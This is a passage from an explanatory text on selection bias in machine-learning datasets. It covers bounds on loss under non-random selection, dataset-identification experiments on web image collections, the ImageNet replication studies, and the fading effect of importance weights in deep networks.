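Researchers could weight UK Biobank because they had detailed census records. A hospital that wants to know how its model would perform nationally usually has much less information. Liu and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the model's average loss in the target population instead of estimating the loss itself.

They divide the variables that drive selection into two groups. For the first group, a, such as age and income, the hospital knows the full distribution in the target population. For the second, b, such as disability, it knows only averages and variances. It needs no labels from outside. The method makes three main assumptions:

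- Among people with the same a and b, selection is unrelated to the model's inputs x and the label y.
- There is overlap between the hospital's patients and the target population.
- The loss is never negative.

The bound is the average, over the hospital's patients, of

w(a) · φ(x, y, a) · ℓ(h(x), y).

The first factor, w(a) = P(a) / P(a | s=1), is an ordinary importance weight for the known variables. The second allows for the others:

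φ(x, y, a) = max over b of P(x, y | a, b, s=1) / P(x, y | a, s=1).

The reasoning behind φ starts with the frequency of any combination of x and y among people in the target population who have the same a. This frequency is an average of the combination's frequencies in the groups defined by b. Nobody knows how large those groups are at each value of a, but the average can't exceed the largest of the frequencies being averaged. By the first assumption, the frequencies within the groups are the same in the hospital as outside it, so the hospital's data are enough to calculate this maximum.

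Suppose that, in one age group, a model raises false alarms for 8 percent of people without a disability and misses the disease in 2 percent. For disabled people, the figures are 5 and 25 percent. The total error rates are therefore 10 and 30 percent. If a fifth of the hospital's patients in this age group are disabled, the measured error is 14 percent. The bound is the sum of the larger figures for each kind of mistake, 8 and 25, which is 33 percent.

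No mix of the two groups could produce an error above 30 percent, so the bound is looser than necessary. Averaging the loss within each group and then taking the larger average would give a bound of 30 percent under the same assumptions. This simpler bound can never be higher than the one Liu and colleagues propose, because they choose the worst group separately for each combination of inputs and label.

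The hospital must also find out which variables belong in b. Liu and colleagues look for weights that make the averages or variances in the hospital's data match those of the target population, and keep the variables that these weights clearly depend on. This procedure scored 0.84 on artificial data and 0.81 on health records with simulated selection, on a scale from 0 to 1 that mainly measures how many of the right variables it finds.

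The health records came from 255,612 participants in All of Us, an American research programme. Liu and colleagues simulated selection by factors such as income and insurance, then compared the bound with the model's actual loss on everyone. They measured log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. A model that always predicts a probability of 50 percent has a log loss of 0.69. The bound was on average 0.06 above the true loss, and no more than 0.17 above it in 95 percent of cases.

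The upper bound on the loss was valid, or very nearly so, in 97 percent of the tests on All of Us and 90 percent of those on artificial data. The best of four weighting methods reached 82 and 50 percent. This comparison favours the bound, because the weighting methods estimate the loss itself, and even a good estimate is often slightly too low. On average, their estimates were about 0.01 below the true loss in All of Us, much closer than the bound. A hospital might prefer weighting for the most likely figure and the bound for a cautious one.

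Liu and colleagues also tested the bound on real selection, using MIMIC-IV, a dataset of more than 200,000 patients from one American hospital. With All of Us as the target population, the bound was close to the true loss for models of high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. Liu and colleagues describe All of Us as nationally representative, but *Increasing Representativeness in the All of Us Cohort Using Inverse Probability Weighting* notes that its participants are volunteers who may differ from the general population. The test therefore shows that the bound worked when both the training data and the target population were selected groups.

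The method works best with a few categorical variables because it has to estimate how common each combination of inputs and label is in every group. This makes it unsuitable for X-rays in its present form. With small samples or strong selection, some groups may be missing from the data, and the calculated bound can then fall below the true loss.

Its first assumption is also hard to meet in medicine. The hospital's records must include every variable that drives selection, and the procedure for finding those variables can't choose the disease that the model predicts. If gallstones themselves bring people to hospital, the assumption fails for a model that predicts gallstones unless the other recorded variables fully explain who is admitted.

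## Web image collections and large neural networks

Developers of image classifiers can collect a thousand times as many examples more easily than a hospital or a bank can, because the web holds billions of photographs. In 2011 the standard image collections had thousands or millions of images, and some now have ten billion. A collection this large and varied might be so close to a random sample of the visual world that non-random selection no longer does much harm. No unbiased sample of the visual world exists to test this against, so researchers compare the collections with one another.

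### Naming the dataset

If two collections were random samples of the same population, no classifier could do better than chance at telling which of them a new image came from. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, used this idea in a test called "Name That Dataset". They trained a support vector machine to name the source of an image, using 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets. It was right for 39 percent of new images, compared with 8 percent for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising with more training data.

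Part of the reason is that the datasets had different purposes, such as showing whole scenes or single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images in five of the datasets. The classifier correctly identified the source of 61 percent of the cars, compared with 20 percent for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly showed cars from the side, ImageNet had many racing cars, and the cars in LabelMe were often partly hidden.

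They also measured the harm to classifiers by training a car classifier on each of six datasets and testing each classifier on all six. They scored how well it ranked images with cars above images without them, with 100 being perfect. The average score was 53.4 on a classifier's own dataset and 27.5 on the others. Both averages give every test set the same weight, so the gap can't come from some datasets being harder. Training images from other datasets still had some value. For finding cars in PASCAL, one LabelMe example was worth about a quarter of a PASCAL example.

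Thirteen years later, Liu and He repeated the test with far larger collections in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024). The three main ones were YFCC (100 million photographs from the website Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). A neural network trained on a million images from each collection correctly identified the source of 84.7 percent of new images, while guessing would be right 33.3 percent of the time.

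Liu and He then tried all 20 ways of choosing three collections out of six, and accuracy was above 80 percent for 16 of them. The other four were the only ones that included both DataComp and LAION, another collection drawn from Common Crawl and filtered in a similar way. Two collections with the same bias are hard to tell apart, so low accuracy on this test wouldn't show that either one is representative.

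A classifier that separates two collections can also supply the importance weights for matching one to the other. If it correctly assigns a 99 percent probability that an image comes from collection A rather than from an equally large sample of B, such images are 99 times as common in A, and matching A to B requires giving each of them a weight of 1/99. When the collections are this easy to tell apart, many of the weights will be extreme and the effective sample size will be small.

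### Content or traces of resizing

To test for memorisation, Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone and trained a network to tell them apart. With up to 10,000 images per set, the network could memorise the training images, but it did no better than guessing on new ones. The high accuracy on real collections therefore reflects patterns that also occur in new images. Even a network with 7,000 parameters, far too few to memorise three million images, reached 72.4 percent accuracy.

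The patterns could still be trivial, such as differences in image compression. Liu and He therefore changed the colours, added noise, blurred the images or shrank them, in both training and testing. Accuracy stayed at 75 percent or more except when they shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels, which lowered it to 68.4 percent. They concluded that the network used more than low-level traces. Twenty machine-learning researchers who took the same test averaged 45.4 percent, although they could browse the training images for as long as they liked.

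Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, suspected that networks trained to tell image collections apart were using the images' original sizes, which differ between collections. Every image is resized to 224 by 224 pixels before the network receives it, but resizing leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. When they gave three trained networks meaningless textures generated at 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned 75 to 83 percent of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size common in CC, the networks assigned about half to CC. Shrinking real images to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarging them again, which blurs the traces, reduced accuracy from about 85 percent to about 70 percent.

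Saleknia and Sabokrou then compared the content of the collections without training on the dataset labels. DINOv2, a network that learns to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same image, turned each image into a list of features. An algorithm sorted the images into three clusters by these features, and the researchers matched the clusters to the collections as well as they could. The match was right for 47 percent of images, and they conclude that the collections differ little in content.

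That conclusion is too strong, because clustering groups images by their largest differences. Suppose two collections are each half dogs and half cats, but one shows the animals indoors and the other outdoors. Clustering could separate the dogs from the cats and so match images to their collections with 50 percent accuracy, the same as guessing, even though the setting distinguishes the collections in every image.

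Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) provide better evidence on content in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. They replaced each image with a partial description and trained a new classifier on the descriptions.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full image | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of what each pixel shows (wall, sky and so on) | 69.8% |
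| Paragraph describing the image | 66.1% |
| One-sentence caption | 63.8% |
| Average colour of the image | 48.5% |
| (Guessing) | 33.3% |

A caption contains no traces of resizing, although poor image quality might affect what the captioning model writes. The collections must therefore differ considerably in what they show. Both groups describe the differences similarly. YFCC has many outdoor scenes and DataComp many product pictures and graphics, while Saleknia and Sabokrou found that CC tends to show people, interiors and clothing. Resizing traces probably explain some of the remaining accuracy. They are better left out of importance weights, as is anything else that affects selection but not the label.

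### Choosing images by eye or by caption

The rule for choosing images can shape a collection as much as their source does. ImageNet was the leading benchmark for image classifiers for nearly a decade. Its makers searched the web for each class of object and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to look at the results and pick the images that showed the object. *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION* (Shirali and Hardt, 2023) investigates what ImageNet would have been like if its images had been chosen without anyone looking at them.

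LAIONet contains 822,000 images in 915 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, drawn from 400 million captioned images in LAION. An image qualified for a class if its caption contained the class's name and was close in meaning to the dictionary definition of the class. The second condition keeps pictures of Puma shoes out of the class for cougars.

Models trained on ImageNet were 5 to 12 percentage points less accurate on LAIONet than on ImageNet's test images. LAIONet's images were significantly more varied than ImageNet's in almost two-thirds of the classes, and the models did worse in classes where this difference was larger.

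Choosing images by eye can have this effect. Suppose 1,000 photographs have "mug" in the caption, and half show a mug alone and half show one partly hidden on a crowded desk. Workers reviewing the photographs accept 90 percent of those with a mug alone and 30 percent of those with a partly hidden one, so three-quarters of the accepted images show a mug alone. If a classifier recognises 90 percent of the mugs shown alone and 60 percent of the partly hidden ones, it scores 82.5 percent on the accepted images and 75 percent on all 1,000.

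A curator who selects images by caption alone can filter only on what the caption contains. Short captions rarely mention angle, lighting or clutter, so the selected images keep most of their natural variety in these respects. A worker who sees an image, however, can reject it for any of them.

Shirali and Hardt support this explanation with three further comparisons. In a later replication of ImageNet, test sets on which the workers agreed less were more varied and more like LAIONet. The original captions of some ImageNet images fitted many other classes better than the images' own class, so the captions alone are unlikely to explain why those images were chosen. The LAION images whose captions were closest to ImageNet's original captions were also more varied than ImageNet's images in almost 70 percent of the classes.

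LAION's selection depended on the images as well as their captions. Its makers discarded every image that CLIP, an OpenAI model trained to match images with text, scored as a poor match for its caption. This filter may have removed some unusual pictures, so unfiltered web images could be even more varied. Some of the lost accuracy might also come from captions that mention an object the picture doesn't clearly show. CLIP's accuracy on LAIONet and ImageNet differed by only two points, which suggests that the labels are sound, but this comparison favours LAIONet because its images had already passed the CLIP filter.

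### Repeating ImageNet's selection

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried to reproduce ImageNet's test set as exactly as possible. They collected candidate images uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the originals, and asked at least ten Mechanical Turk workers whether each one showed the intended object. The share who said yes is the image's selection frequency. They also had workers rate some of the original images, then chose 10,000 new ones to match the originals' spread of selection frequencies in each class.

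Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent. With 10,000 images, chance could account for about one point of the drop.

The ranking of the models hardly changed between the old test set and the new one, and each extra point of accuracy on the old set went with 1.1 extra points on the new one. This is evidence against explaining the drop in accuracy by overfitting to the old test set, which researchers had used for years to choose between models. The newest models had benefited most from this practice, so they should have lost the most accuracy. The results don't exclude a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount, but Recht and colleagues think slightly harder images are the more likely cause of the drop.

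Three test sets assembled from the same candidate images showed how much the choice of images matters. All three were checked by hand for wrong labels.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Any image with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
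| The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The rule made a difference of about 14 points, as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet (the oldest) and a few models designed to match it.

The first row is puzzling because the original images had an average frequency of 0.71, so the matched ones should have been about equally easy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced much of the discrepancy to noise in the worker ratings. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image, and how best to interpret that estimate depends on where the image came from.

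Suppose every image is either clear, meaning 90 percent of workers would select it, or doubtful, meaning 50 percent would. Suppose also that ImageNet is 80 percent clear because its makers have already filtered it, while the new Flickr candidates are 80 percent doubtful. Among ImageNet images that exactly seven of ten workers selected, two-thirds are clear, and the average true selection frequency is 76 percent. Among Flickr candidates with the same score, nine in ten are doubtful, and the average is 54 percent. Matching the two groups on that score therefore replaces easy images with harder ones, even though no worker made a systematic mistake.

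More ratings per image reduce the problem. Engstrom and colleagues analysed a simple model in which the matched set is a mixture of the intended images and ordinary candidates. With n workers per image, the share of ordinary candidates is k/(n + k), where k depends on how widely the true frequencies vary. If k is 4, the share is 29 percent with ten workers and 9 percent with 40.

They collected new ratings from 40 workers per image. The average frequency was 85 percent for the original images and 81 percent for the replicated ones, whereas the first study had found it slightly higher for the replicated ones. When they reweighted the new test set to match the original on these ratings, the average accuracy gap fell from 11.7 points to 5.7. Allowing for the noise that remained even with 40 workers reduced it to 3.6 points, with a margin of error of 1.5. The remaining gap could come from other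 differences between the images or from overfitting to the old test set.

The correction explains why the new images were harder, but the models still did worse on them. How readily people recognised the images differed by about five points, while the models' accuracy differed by about eight. An ImageNet accuracy figure is therefore specific to one group of workers and one rule for using their answers.

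### Why importance weights fade in deep networks

Weighting the images in a collection changes a simple model because the model can't classify them all correctly, and the weights determine which ones it gets wrong. A deep network can often classify every training image correctly, which leaves no training errors for the weights to shift from one image to another.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether weights still matter in that case. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs with 5,000 pictures of each and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights clearly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs, but most of the effect had gone after 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data). They trained each model nine times and took the majority label for each test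 image. For a typical image, 82 percent of the differently weighted models gave the same label. Single runs that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78 percent of the time. The effect of the weights also faded in a network that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

The usual loss function explains why. Let m be an example's margin, which is the network's score for the correct label and is positive when the prediction is right. With weight w, the example adds

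w · log(1 + e^(−m))

to the total loss, which is close to w · e^(−m) when m is large. Once all the predictions are right, the network can reduce the loss further just by multiplying every score by a growing factor c. The example then adds about

w · e^(−cm) = e^(−c(m − (ln w)/c)).

A weight of w therefore has the same effect as reducing the margin by (ln w)/c. For w = 256, the reduction is 5.5 when c is 1 and 0.055 when c is 100. As training continues, c grows and the effect of the weight shrinks toward zero.

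Byrd and Lipton took the idea from a proof by Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers. If a straight boundary can separate the labels, long training moves the classifier's boundary towards that of a hard-margin support vector machine, which depends only on where the examples lie. Removing examples, unlike giving them a low weight, can change which ones lie closest to the boundary.

The experiments weighted examples by label, as a correction for label shift would, but the formula doesn't depend on where the weights come from, so the effect of weights for covariate shift should fade in the same way. Weighted test scores are unaffected because they don't involve training.

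### Ways to keep the effect of the weights

One remedy is to stop training early, before the weights have lost their influence. Another is L2 regularisation, which penalises large coefficients and so limits how far c can grow. Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation restored some of the weights' effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between a network's layers, also did, though they couldn't say exactly why. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not help. It is often used for the same purposes as L2 regularisation, but it doesn't limit c.

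These remedies make the effect of a weight depend on settings that have nothing to do with selection. A weight of 9 reduces the margin by 0.44 if regularisation holds c at 5, and by 0.22 if it holds c at 10. The correction for selection requires the example to count nine times as much, and neither setting guarantees that. A developer would have to tune the penalty on data from the target population, and those data may not exist.

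Changing the loss is a third possibility. The weights fade because the usual loss shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. If an example's loss shrank like 1/m² instead, a weighted example would add

w/(cm)² = 1/(c · m/√w)².

A weight of 256 would then act like dividing the margin by 16, however large c became. The weight would keep influencing the boundary, but through margins rather than the number of mistakes, so the resulting classifier might not be the best one for the target population.

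Later theory gives weights a larger role than the experiments suggest. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021) shows that weights affect how fast training converges in linear models of separable data. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), when training length is limited, the benefit of weights depends on how they change the margins and how well they balance the training and target distributions. But *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated some of Byrd and Lipton's experiments and again found that weights had a strong effect early in training that later disappeared.

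These results apply to networks that fit their whole training set. A model that passes only a few times over billions of noisy captions may never do so, and weights could then keep more of their effect. Developers of such models often change the mix of images directly. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) describes two examples. The makers of the MetaCLIP collections balanced subsets of Common Crawl to resemble the data behind the original CLIP. The makers of the DFN collections used a trained network to score image–text pairs and kept the best. This second method resembles the selection of images for ImageNet, but a network makes the judgments that human workers made there.

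### Whether scale is enough

The main argument for large web collections is their variety. CLIP keeps its accuracy on unfamiliar images better than models trained on ImageNet do, and the likely main cause is its more diverse training images. Shirali and Hardt cite a 2022 study by Fang and colleagues, which found that the size of the training set, the use of captions, and CLIP's training method did not account for this robustness.

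Liu and He also found a benefit from variety. They trained networks without labels on each of six image collections and measured the loss on all six. A network trained on a mixture, with a sixth of its images from each collection, had the lowest average loss, 1.871 compared with 1.912 for the best single collection. The total number of images was the same, so the gain came from mixing. Mixing reduced the effect of a mismatch between training and test images but did not remove it, since on every collection the network trained on that collection alone had a lower loss than the one trained on the mixture.

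Size helps in a different way, by supplying enough examples of rare things. If one web image in a million shows a certain kind of wheelchair, a collection of 400 million images has about 400 of them and a collection of ten billion has about 10,000. The share is the same, but 10,000 examples are enough to learn from. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a survey of vision-language models, reports that ALIGN, which was trained on hundreds of millions of images with noisy captions, matched or beat models trained in the ordinary way on ImageNet in many tasks.

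More images can't help with things people seldom put online, and they can't correct selection that depends on the label. Suppose 10 percent of the bananas in photographs are green, and people mention the colour in 40 percent of captions for green bananas but in only 2 percent for yellow ones. Of 1,000 captions, 40 will say "green" and 18 "yellow". Most captions that state a colour will therefore say "green", and a model that learns banana colours from them will reproduce that bias however many captions it is trained on.

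Recent work finds that such gaps persist in vision-language models, which learn from images and text together. *From Pixels to Prompts* warns that web collections pass on the web's stereotypes and geographic skew, and that loose captions can lead models to rely on accidental correlations unless developers add more carefully curated data. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* evaluated 194 public models with between 63 million and 3.6 billion parameters, trained on collections of up to ten billion image–text pairs, and reached the conclusion in its title. The filtered DFN-5B was one of its best training sets by average model performance, although it is half the size of the largest. As of 2026, the evidence supports collecting from more varied sources and choosing carefully among the results, but not relying on size alone. The comparison of protein-structure models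 trained on more and less data supported the same conclusion.

Generating extra images may not fill the gaps in a collection. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each of YFCC, CC and DataComp, then tested whether a classifier could identify which generator had produced an image. It was right 77.6 percent of the time, compared with 82 percent for real photographs, so the generators had reproduced most of the differences between the collections.
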